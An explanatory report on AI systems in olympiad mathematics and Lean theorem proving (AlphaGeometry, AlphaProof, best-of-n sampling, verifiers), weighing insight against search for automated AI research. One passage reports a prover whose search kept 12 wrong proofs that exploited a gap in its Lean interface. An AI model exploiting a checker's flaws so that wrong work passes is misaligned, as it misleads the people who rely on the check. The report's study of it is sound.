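# What AI results in olympiad mathematics and formal theorem proving show about insight without trial and error

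## Olympiad problems, proof checkers and the places where trial and error can occur

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six hard problems. Since 2024 it has also been a prominent test of AI reasoning, and AI systems have risen from a silver-medal score to perfect scores. Some of these systems wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer program can check, while others wrote ordinary mathematical prose. The results bear on whether a sufficiently able AI researcher could reach findings by reasoning, and so need fewer costly experiments.

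People ask this mostly about research on AI itself, where an experiment often means training a model, which uses a lot of computing power, or compute. If AI systems take over that research while the stock of chips stays fixed, a shortage of experiments may slow progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives the sceptic's case: "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." The reply is that smarter researchers have better ideas, design better and smaller experiments, and stop the hopeless ones early. The note cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one.

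Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the sceptic's numbers are not much stronger. They come from applying economists' estimates of how well labour can substitute for capital to AI research. Those estimates imply that unlimited research talent with fixed compute would speed up progress by between 2 and 100 times. Forethought finds anything below 10 implausible, and objects that the estimates account for more workers but not smarter ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) still called the evidence on compute mixed.

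An olympiad contestant has pen, paper and a few hours, and nobody says whether an idea is working. If a machine can solve the problems under the same conditions, that suggests reasoning alone can achieve a lot. But Chan and colleagues attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding partly to fast feedback that a computer can verify: models make their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. This is closer to experiment than to pure reasoning, though each experiment takes very little effort. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms that train AI models could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. Whether the mathematics results support such a hope depends on how much trial and error was needed to produce them.

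### The contest

The exam takes two days, with three problems and four and a half hours each day. Every problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42, and in some years none of the more than 600 contestants achieves it, according to the IMO. The IMO's *Regulations* allow only writing and drawing instruments, which rules out books, calculators and computers. Team leaders and the host country's coordinators mark each script separately against an agreed scheme, then settle on a whole number from 0 to 7, which can include points for partial progress. About half the contestants get medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about the top twelfth get gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) records that 58 of 609 contestants reached that year's gold threshold of 29 points.

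Full marks on an olympiad problem require a complete proof. A lucky guess at the final answer earns little, so a machine cannot get a high score that way.

The problems are also meant to be new. Under the IMO rules, a country should not propose a problem that has appeared in any other competition. Other contests are looser. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, note that 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination had close analogues online before the exam, so a model could do well partly by adapting solutions it had already seen. A new problem can still be solved with an old method, so unfamiliarity is a matter of degree for people as well as machines. Human contestants sometimes train for thousands of hours, and much of what they learn is techniques that have worked before.

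### Formal proofs and Lean

A proof in ordinary prose needs a competent reader to judge it. A formal proof is one in a language so precise that a program can do the judging. The language that matters most here is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. In systems of this kind, the official Lean textbook explains, every step has to rest on earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to basic axioms. Here is a complete Lean proof that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true:

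```lean
theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line states the theorem, where `p` and `q` are propositions, `∧` means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The second line is the proof. It takes a proof `h` of "p and q", extracts the right half (a proof of q) and the left half (a proof of p), and joins them in that order. If the two halves were swapped, Lean would reject the proof, because it would establish "p and q" instead of "q and p".

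*The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) distinguishes proof assistants from automated theorem provers. With a proof assistant, the user writes both the statement and the proof, and the program checks them. An automated theorem prover is given only the statement and must find a proof or fail. When an AI system writes proofs in Lean, the system has to find the proof, and Lean checks it.

Lean checks a proof against the problem statement as someone typed it, so a person still has to confirm that the typed statement matches the original problem. The software can also have bugs. In 2026 a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's check because of a bug and failed once the developers fixed it. Even so, Lean's checks are far closer to perfect than those available in most other fields.

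### Sampling and reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore write two different proofs when given the same problem twice. Each complete run is called a sample, or an attempt.

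In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem and receives a reward based on the result, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. With a proof checker such as Lean, the reward can be 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. The silver-medal system of 2024 learned in roughly this way. According to Google DeepMind, it tried to prove or disprove millions of formal statements over several weeks, and each proof that passed the check made the model better at solving harder problems.

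This works without anyone showing the model how to solve a problem, but the model has to succeed now and then. If every attempt at a problem scores 0, the rewards don't indicate which came closest.

### Where the failures can hide

An exam score reflects only the submitted solution. Trial and error can occur before submission in three places: training, attempts at the problem itself, and the selection of one finished attempt from several.

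Trial and error is easiest to overlook when it happens during training, because training ends before the exam starts. A model may solve an exam problem on its first try after failing at millions of other problems in training.

During the exam, a system may start the same problem many times, or search through possible proof steps and back out of dead ends. Lean is of limited help in such a search because a step it confirms as valid may still lead nowhere. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a verifier of finished work may be no use for choosing between half-finished pieces. A system can also keep training during the contest. The 2024 system did this by practising on variations of the contest problems until it found a full solution, which took up to three days for some problems.

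Failed attempts can also occur within what looks like a single attempt. Current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and it may contain many false starts that never reach the final proof, much like a human contestant's rough paper. Huang and Yang allowed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro its maximum of 32,768 thinking tokens per query, and found that it almost always used all of them on its first pass at an IMO problem. These failures differ from others in that the model must notice them itself, with no outside signal that a line has gone wrong. They also use fewer scarce resources. An AI researcher that abandons ten bad ideas in thought has used only some tokens, whereas one that abandons them after testing has used ten training runs, which are scarce. So failed lines within a chain count as trial and error, but they weaken the case for reasoning in place of experiment much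 less than failures that an outside check had to catch.

Selection begins once there are several finished attempts. In best-of-n, a system makes n attempts and submits the one that a verifier rates best. A verifier is anything that judges a candidate proof: Lean, a person, or a language model instructed to grade. Huang and Yang used the same language model as solver and grader. It listed the errors and gaps in its proof and then repaired them, and the procedure accepted a proof only after five clean checks in a row. They ran the whole procedure as many times as needed. Because they used existing models without further training, they added trial and error only in attempts and selection.

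### What repeated attempts buy

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model solves a certain problem in 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 128 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. The extra attempts raise the chance of success without making the model any better at mathematics.

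If p is an average over many problems, the formula overestimates the model's chance of success, because some problems are far harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on a set of 128 competition problems. The model solved 27% of them on an average try. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. More attempts hardly help unless a model can occasionally solve the problem.

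The larger catch is that 92% is the chance that a correct proof exists somewhere in the pile. Someone still has to find it. Iyengar derives the chance of submitting a correct answer when the system picks at random among the attempts that the verifier accepts:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt at all, and a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted. The right-hand factor is the chance that anything gets through, and a / s is the share of what gets through that is correct. Applied to the model with p = 0.02, and a verifier that never turns down a correct proof, the formula gives these results:

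| Share of wrong proofs the verifier accepts | Chance of submitting a correct proof after 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% (a perfect checker) | 92% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 100% (no checking at all) | 2% |

A verifier that accepts one in twenty wrong proofs reduces this model's success rate by more than two thirds. Wrong proofs outnumber correct ones 49 to 1, so even a small rate of false accepts lets through many wrong proofs for each correct one. Without any checking, a proof picked from 128 attempts is no more likely to be correct than a single attempt.

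Measurements on real models show the same gap. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, found that the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising, to above 95%, after the usual ways of picking an answer had stopped improving at around 100 samples. Using the samples released with that study, Iyengar puts the accuracy of majority voting near 43% on competition problems, 98% of which had a correct answer among the samples. Voting is also not much use for olympiad proofs, because it counts identical final answers and two correct proofs that run to pages will hardly ever match.

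Few fields have a verifier as good as Lean. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant and numerical answers with a key as cases with a sound verifier, and says that most other fields have none. Two AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described the same difficulty in their own field. They said that AI systems can produce plenty of research ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good from the bad.

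### Telling insight from search

Deductive insight here means reaching a solution by reasoning from what is given, with few failed attempts and no outside feedback. Verified search means making many attempts and keeping those that a verifier accepts. A system with insight should solve problems within a few attempts and without a verifier, even when the problems are unfamiliar. A system that relies on search should do badly on a single attempt, improve with more attempts, and get much worse results without the verifier.

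A success rate that rises with more attempts is not enough by itself to show that a model is searching, because the formula rises for any p strictly between 0 and 1. The success rate on a single attempt is more informative. A model with p = 0.5 needs four attempts to reach 94%, slightly better than the 2% model manages with 128.

Most real systems combine insight and search. A model may need real insight to have even a 2% chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt, and search then improves its odds through repeated attempts. Training makes the two even harder to tell apart. If reinforcement learning raises p from 0.02 to 0.5, trial and error that would have happened during the exam has already happened on other problems, and the computation it took is spread over every later use of the model. This report calls that amortised search. On a problem that resembles the training problems,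 it can produce a correct proof at the first attempt without a verifier, exactly as insight would. For an AI researcher, the difference would appear on a question unlike anything in its training, where earlier practice helps less and each new check may require a training run.

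## AlphaGeometry: a deduction engine, a language model and the search between them

Geometry is the branch of olympiad mathematics where insight and search are easiest to tell apart, because the best-known AI system for it divides the work between two programs. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this system, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. A deduction engine derives facts about a diagram by fixed rules, and a language model suggests points to add when the engine gets stuck. The engine makes no choices, so any insight has to come from the language model's suggestions.

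AlphaGeometry uses a narrower language than Lean, made for geometry, with terms for facts such as "these three points lie on one line". *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), a later Google DeepMind paper, reports that Lean's library had such large gaps in geometry at the time that it was impractical even to state many olympiad problems. The narrower language could express 75% of the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, excluding combinatorial ones, which gave Trinh and colleagues a test set of 30. People had to translate the problems by hand, and *NL2AGBench* (2026) still describes that translation as a key bottleneck.

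### The deduction engine

The engine has two parts. The first is a list of if-then rules. One rule is that if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, then the angles APB and AQB are equal. The second part does algebra on angles, lengths and ratios. It writes each known equality as a linear equation and solves the equations together. For example, it concludes that b = d from a − b = b − c and a − d = d − c, since both b and d lie halfway between a and c. The two parts alternate until neither finds anything new, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors.

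The engine derives every fact it can, but only about points already in the diagram. For example, given a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the engine finds no proof that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, makes a proof possible. Triangles ABD and ACD have matching sides: AB = AC by assumption, BD = DC because D is the midpoint, and AD belongs to both. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

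Every step after the choice of D is mechanical. An added point like D is called an auxiliary construction, and choosing one is hard because the options are unlimited. A solver can add midpoints, reflections, intersections or centres of circles, and each new point makes further ones possible.

### Learning constructions from random diagrams

Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They began with nearly a billion random sets of assumptions, each describing a diagram. The engine deduced every fact it could from each set. For each fact, a second procedure traced the proof backwards to find the points and assumptions it used. If the proof used a point that was not needed to state the fact, that point counted as an auxiliary construction.

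Suppose a random diagram contains an isosceles triangle ABC and the midpoint D of its base. The engine derives that two angles are equal, and its proof uses D, although the result concerns only A, B and C. The procedure therefore moves D from the problem statement to the solution, which produces a training example in which the right move is to add the midpoint. Nobody has to solve the problem to create this example, because the engine found the proof before the problem was written.

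The job ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours, or about 820 years on a single processor. After removing duplicates, Trinh and colleagues had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million contained an auxiliary construction. None of the 100 million theorems matched any of the 30 test problems. The language model has 151 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on all 100 million proofs, then again on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

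The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and it never attempted a problem during training. The trial and error took place earlier, in the random diagrams. Each diagram was a small experiment whose result the engine could work out with little computation, and the model learned from the collected results. So this is also amortised search, even though the model learned only from finished proofs.

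### The loop, and the model's share of the result

On a new problem, the engine runs first. If it finds no proof, the model suggests a construction, the engine deduces what follows from the larger diagram, and the loop repeats. The system explores many sequences of constructions at once using beam search. In each round, the model makes 32 suggestions for every diagram the system has kept, and the system then keeps the 512 resulting diagrams that the model scores highest. With a limit of 16 rounds, these settings allow about 230,000 suggestions per problem.

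AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average gold medallist's marks on the same problems were equivalent to 25.9 solutions and the average silver medallist's to 22.9. The comparison is rough because the human figures include partial credit and the contestants worked from ordinary language without a computer. AlphaGeometry's proofs were readable enough that the coach of the US team recommended full marks for its solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems.

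Trinh and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or weakened:

| Setting | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first round of training | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry with 20% of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry keeping 8 diagrams per round instead of 512 | 21 |
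| AlphaGeometry with 2 rounds instead of 16 | 21 |
| Full AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 14 of the 25 problems without any suggestion from the language model, and the model's suggestions added the other 11. Hand-written rules, the best alternative to the model, had already added four to the engine's 14, so the model's lead was seven problems. GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, added only one. The model's first round of training, which consists mostly of proofs without constructions, added four problems. That makes sense if a good construction is one that this particular engine can use, because the model then has to learn what the engine can do.

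The cut from 512 diagrams to 8 shows that the model usually ranks a useful construction near the top. The cut to two rounds shows that one or two added points are enough for most of these problems. Both settings still allow far more than a single attempt, with nearly 4,000 suggestions for eight diagrams over 16 rounds and about 1,000 for two rounds. The model narrowed an endless choice of constructions to a set that the engine could work through by brute force.

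### AlphaGeometry 2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues improved every part of the system in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). The first version's language could not express moving points, linear equations between lengths or angles, or questions of the form "find the angle". Adding these raised the share of 2000–2024 IMO geometry problems it could express from 66% to 88%. A new engine cut a run that had taken almost 20 minutes to about 3.4 seconds. The training set grew to about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary constructions. Chervonyi and colleagues note in the journal version that the system again used no reinforcement learning.

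AlphaGeometry 2 also changed the search. It runs several search trees at once, some deep and narrow, others shallow and wide, using different language models. When an attempt fails, the system saves whatever the engine proved about the original problem in a shared database, and the other attempts can use those facts. A failed attempt therefore makes later ones more likely to succeed, whereas the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that attempts are independent.

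The 45 IMO geometry problems from those years became 50 when translated, because some have several parts. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50, or 84%, compared with 27 for the first version and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. Its language could not express six of the eight it missed, so it solved 42 of the 44 it could attempt.

The same paper reports a direct test of how good the model's first idea is. The full system solved 42 of the 50 problems. The engine solved 16 of these alone, and the other 26 needed a construction. When the model gave only its single most probable answer, the system solved 2 of those 26. With 32 varied answers and no search tree, it solved 9. One full search tree solved 38 of the 50 problems, 22 more than the engine alone, and the combined trees solved all 26. Poor results from one attempt and large gains from many attempts with a perfect filter are characteristic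 of search. The test is a little harsh, because the model had to answer without written reasoning, while a contestant can try and discard ideas on rough paper. It is still strong evidence against the view that the model usually finds the right construction on its first attempt.

Even so, some of the constructions look inspired. Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180 degrees, one of them formed by the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle and the midpoints of two sides. Those points are hard to use together in arguments about angles, so people usually turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point that made a right angle, which produced the similar triangles the proof needed. It found the solution within 30 seconds. Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the solution all seven points, which counted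 towards Google DeepMind's combined silver-medal score. Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of the system's solutions.

### Solvers without a neural network

That judgement is harder to defend given what simpler programs can do. Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, turns geometry into algebra. In the isosceles example, place B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes (x + 1)² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², which simplifies to x = 0. The angles at B and C are equal if y/(x + 1) = y/(1 − x), which simplifies to xy = 0. The second equation follows from the first, so the theorem is true. Wu's method does this kind of elimination systematically for much larger sets of equations.

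The algebraic proof does not use a midpoint, so the need for an auxiliary construction came from the engine's way of reasoning. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that Wu's method can in principle settle all 30 test problems, though without producing a proof that people can read. In practice the equations often become too large, and the researchers credited the method with solving 10 problems, each within 48 hours.

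Sinha and colleagues reran Wu's method in JGEX, an existing geometry program, and solved 15 problems, though they could translate only 26 into its format. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each and took three minutes for the other. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's deduction engine together solved 21 problems, with no neural network and a limit of five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, so the two systems together solved 27.

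Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, went further and replaced the language model with a program that adds points at random and then runs a deduction engine. It solved 25 of the 30 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry. A second version uses the diagram's coordinates to find points that create coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point, or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. It picks at random among these points, adds up to six, runs the engine, and starts again if there is no proof. With 4,096 attempts per problem, this version solved 28 of the 30 on a 64-core machine without a graphics processor. It also solved the geometry problems of the 2024 and 2025 IMOs in under 20 seconds each, so the quick solution of Problem 4 in 2024 is not good evidence of geometric insight.

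Duan and colleagues also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs, so they credit it with 24. In the proof for Problem 1 of 2020, one step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line.

These results are not a clean comparison of random and learned choices of points. Duan and colleagues wrote their own engine, which is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point. That engine may account for some of the 25 problems they solved with random points. On their harder set of 409 problems, they solved 204 with random points and 177 with AlphaGeometry, but they ran AlphaGeometry with only 16 diagrams per round so that it would finish in time on their machine. The comparison does show that the hand-written rules in the 2024 paper were a weak baseline, so the model's seven-problem lead over them is weaker evidence for the benefit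 of learning than it appeared.

### What the learned model still adds

A fairer test keeps the engine fixed and changes only what chooses the points. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GenesisGeo*, did this with an engine of their own. They compared the coincidence-seeking method of Duan and colleagues with a trained model of 2 billion parameters, in one version that reads only text and another that also sees the diagram:

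| What chooses the added points | Set of 30 | Set of 95 | Set of 409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (engine alone) | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| Coincidences and chance, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| Model reading text | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Model reading text and diagram | 29 | 63 | 278 |

The better model adds three, four and eight problems. The text model, which is more similar to AlphaGeometry, adds two on the smallest set and none on the others. Zhu and colleagues warn that the search budgets are not directly comparable, and the model's search tree had room for about 34,000 suggestions. Duan and colleagues reached 287 on the largest set with their own engine. A learned model probably helps here, but the gain is small compared with the gain from adding points at all.

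Learned models may also find shorter proofs. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a newer model that sometimes needs fewer added points than AlphaGeometry. Zhu and colleagues found a proof of Problem 6 from 2008 with two added points, and they say AlphaGeometry 2 needed more than ten. But Duan and colleagues' program, which uses no learned model, also found a proof of that problem with two.

The best argument for learning is that it can need much less training data. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a general language model to work with a geometry engine, using about 13,000 examples compared with AlphaGeometry 2's 300 million. The model reasons in ordinary language, proposes a construction or an intermediate claim, reads the engine's reply and tries again, for up to 200 steps.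 It solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems, but only 35 when it could not propose intermediate claims. For the same total number of steps, longer runs worked better than more runs, so the model was making some use of its failures. But each problem got 256 runs, which allows about 51,000 exchanges with the engine, so the trial and error had moved from the training data to the work on each problem.

### Why guessing works so well in geometry

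Siddharth Bhat, one of Sinha's co-authors, compares IMO geometry to a chess endgame, where little room for manoeuvre remains. A nearly complete procedure handles the deduction, so only the choice of construction is left to insight. The search for a construction is often shallow. If a diagram offers 100 plausible points and a proof needs one particular point, a random choice finds it once in 100 attempts on average. If the proof needs three particular points in order, the odds fall to one in a million. A model that narrows each choice to 10 candidates improves the odds to one in 1,000.

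A good sense of where to look should therefore matter most on deep problems, but the evidence there is thinner. Duan and colleagues solved two of the 22 hardest of the 409 problems, with 8,192 attempts each, while random points and the reduced AlphaGeometry solved none. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts had proposed for the IMO but that never appeared there, and one of its featured solutions to IMO shortlist problems uses more than ten added points. Choosing points at random would be very unlikely to produce that particular set. However, AlphaGeometry 2 still needed a group of models and search trees to find it, and a shorter proof may exist.

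The other reason guessing works is that a wrong guess takes very little computing time. Duan and colleagues' engine takes 1.75 seconds on an average test problem. At that speed, 4,096 failed guesses take about two hours on one processor core, or two minutes on 64. An AI researcher who needs a training run to test each guess cannot work that way, and would depend much more on the first few ideas being good. AlphaGeometry 2's model was weak on that measure, with 2 problems in 26.

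## AlphaProof: learning from a proof checker, and what it cost

AlphaGeometry could use an engine for deduction because a short list of rules covers most of olympiad geometry. Algebra, number theory and combinatorics have no such engine, so a prover has to choose every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, learned to do this by attempting millions of problems, with feedback from the proof checker Lean.

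### A proof as a series of tactics

People mostly write Lean proofs using tactics, which are commands that either prove the current goal or replace it with simpler goals. Lean runs each tactic straight away and displays what is left to prove, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. AlphaProof builds proofs the same way, with a neural network that suggests the next tactic.

One tactic can do a lot of work. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO concerns four numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. It asks for a proof that

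(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) × a^a × b^b × c^c × d^d < 1.

The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* prints AlphaProof's proof, which has only two main steps. The first applies a library theorem about weighted averages, which implies that a^a × b^b × c^c × d^d is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The proof then only needs to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1. The second step proves this with `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that proves the goal. AlphaProof gave the tactic a few expressions to use, such as (a − b)³.

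A contestant would call the first step the idea. The second step is a small search that Lean runs inside a single tactic. A short proof can therefore hide a lot of computation, and the printed version also omits every tactic that AlphaProof tried and abandoned.

### Eighty million practice problems

The network has 3 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as AlphaGeometry's language model. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey of the field, Google DeepMind first trained it on 300 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. Each step pairs a proof state (what is known and what is left to prove) with the tactic a person used there. After this stage the network could suggest plausible tactics, but Mathlib covers general theory and contains little that helps with olympiad problems.

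Many contest problems are available in ordinary language, but very few are in Lean. To get enough Lean problems for reinforcement learning, Google DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate problem statements into Lean, a task called autoformalization. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), a paper on a similar prover for security protocols, reports that about one million problems became roughly 80 million formal statements, an average of 80 versions per problem.

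Some translations are wrong. Suppose the original problem asks for a proof that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive x, and the translation leaves out the word "positive". The Lean statement is then false, because x = −1 gives −2. This does little harm in training, because disproving a false statement is as good practice as proving a true one. In the main training run, AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement in half of its attempts.

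### Learning from verdicts

In each round of training, a scheduler picks a statement and AlphaProof searches for a proof or disproof within a set budget of simulations. Each simulation is one pass from the original goal down to a new position in the search. A statement starts with 250 simulations, and each failure raises its budget by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, which it reaches after 27 failures. The steps of successful proofs become training examples for the network.

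After eight attempts at a statement, the scheduler starts to weight it according to the results. Statements that AlphaProof proves on some attempts but not others get full weight. Those it has never proved or disproved get a tenth of that, those it proves reliably get a thousandth, and those it has disproved are removed. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which describes a much smaller open system of the same design, explains that this concentrates practice at the edge of the prover's ability.

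AlphaProof takes training examples only from searches that prove the whole statement, as *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* notes, so a search that proves three of four goals but not the last contributes nothing. AlphaProof therefore learns little from each attempt and compensates by making many.

Kripner and Straka also give the computing time that Google DeepMind reported. Autoformalization, which wrote the practice problems, took 100,000 TPU-days, and the main reinforcement learning, in which the system learned to solve them, took 80,000. A TPU-day is one day's work by one of Google's AI chips, so the total is nearly 500 years on a single chip. The reinforcement learning averaged only about 86 seconds of one chip's time for each of the 80 million statements.

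Training on a checker's verdicts can also reward proofs that exploit flaws in the checker. Kripner and Straka's prover found 12 wrong proofs that passed its interface to Lean, because the interface skipped part of Lean's final check. Nobody had trained the prover to exploit this gap, but the search kept any proof that passed. Lean itself rejected the proofs, so the researchers could find the fault and repair the interface. In a field without a more reliable check, wrong answers like these would have counted as successes and shaped later training.

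### How the search works

Suppose the goal is to prove that, for natural numbers n and m, n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. One approach is to consider separately whether each number is zero, which splits the goal into four, all of which must be proved. When there are several tactics to choose from, only one has to work. AlphaProof's search tree tracks both kinds of branching and treats each goal created by a split as a separate problem.

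This can save a lot of work. If each of the four goals can be proved by one of ten candidate tactics, separate searches need at most 40 trials, whereas guessing all four tactics together could take 10,000. Lean makes the saving possible by confirming each goal as soon as a tactic proves it, so a failure on one goal doesn't undo a success on another. A judge who sees only finished proofs can't confirm goals one at a time.

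The saving disappears when goals share an unknown. To prove 2 ≤ 5 through a third number m, one has to show that 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. A value of m that makes one goal true may make the other false, so the search has to handle them together.

The search also needs a rule for where to look next. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe an open prover modelled on AlphaProof that gives each candidate tactic a score of this form:

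γ^k + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here k is the number of further steps the network predicts after the tactic, and γ is 0.99, so the first term is larger when the network predicts fewer remaining steps. P is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this tactic there, and c is a factor that grows slowly with N. The second term favours tactics that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search must choose between goals that all need proofs, it starts with the hardest rather than the easiest, because work on the others is wasted if that one fails.

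AlphaProof considers few tactics at each position. The network generates six at a time, and generates more for a position only if the search keeps returning to it. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, AlphaProof's settings allow a second batch after about 2,150 visits and a third after about 6,800. A search with the opening budget of 250 simulations therefore never gets past the first six tactics at any position. The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the network does nearly all the narrowing before the search begins. If the right tactic is not among those the network generates, a longer search of the same tree will not find it.

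### Practice on variants of one problem

During the 2024 contest, AlphaProof practiced on variations of the problems, a method called test-time reinforcement learning, or test-time RL. This can involve millions of variants of a single problem, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof starts with a limit of 125 simulations per variant and doubles it after every failure.

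Rute (2024), in the Lean forum discussion *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, relays examples of variants from Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, such as restricting a statement to even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit. People do something similar when they try n = 1, 2 and 3 before the general case.

Rute argues that independent attempts waste effort because nothing passes from one to the next. Tree search is better because many attempts share the same opening steps, but difficulty with a type of goal in one branch doesn't inform the search when a similar goal appears in another. Reinforcement learning changes the network, so a technique that works on one variant becomes more likely everywhere. According to Rute, Kohli also said that earlier methods could not solve the 2024 problems even with months of computing.

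So test-time RL gets more out of each trial, but it still depends on running a huge number of trials and checking each one. The closest equivalent in AI research is the common practice of trying an idea on many small models before training a large one. However, a result on a small model is only a rough guide to the large one, whereas a proved variant is certainly true.

### What extra computing bought

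*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports how often AlphaProof solved past IMO problems, written in Lean, at four levels of computing per problem:

| Computing per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Test-time RL | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
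| 500 TPU-days | Test-time RL | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest, which is a little over 18 doublings. Over that range, each doubling added about 1.5 percentage points in algebra, 2 in number theory and half a point in combinatorics.

The step from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours is the cleanest test of search because only the amount of computing changes. With 360 times as much computing, AlphaProof gained 8 points in algebra. If it had a 1% chance of solving a problem in 2 TPU-minutes, 360 independent attempts of that length would produce at least one success with a probability of 1 − 0.99^360, or 97%. To the extent that a long search resembles many short ones, most of the algebra problems still unsolved after 12 TPU-hours must therefore have had a chance well below 1% at the start. The same increase in search added 23 points in number theory, where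 many more problems were apparently within reach.

The two largest budgets add test-time RL (practice on variants of the problem) as well as more computing, and the table has no result for tree search alone at 50 TPU-days. If tree search had kept gaining at its earlier rate per doubling, a hundredfold increase in computing would have added roughly 6 points in algebra, 2 in combinatorics and 18 in number theory. The actual gains were 15, 4 and 9, so test-time RL probably helped in algebra and combinatorics. The smaller gain in number theory may only mean that few easy problems remained, but with that result, the table doesn't support a general claim that test-time RL beats longer search.

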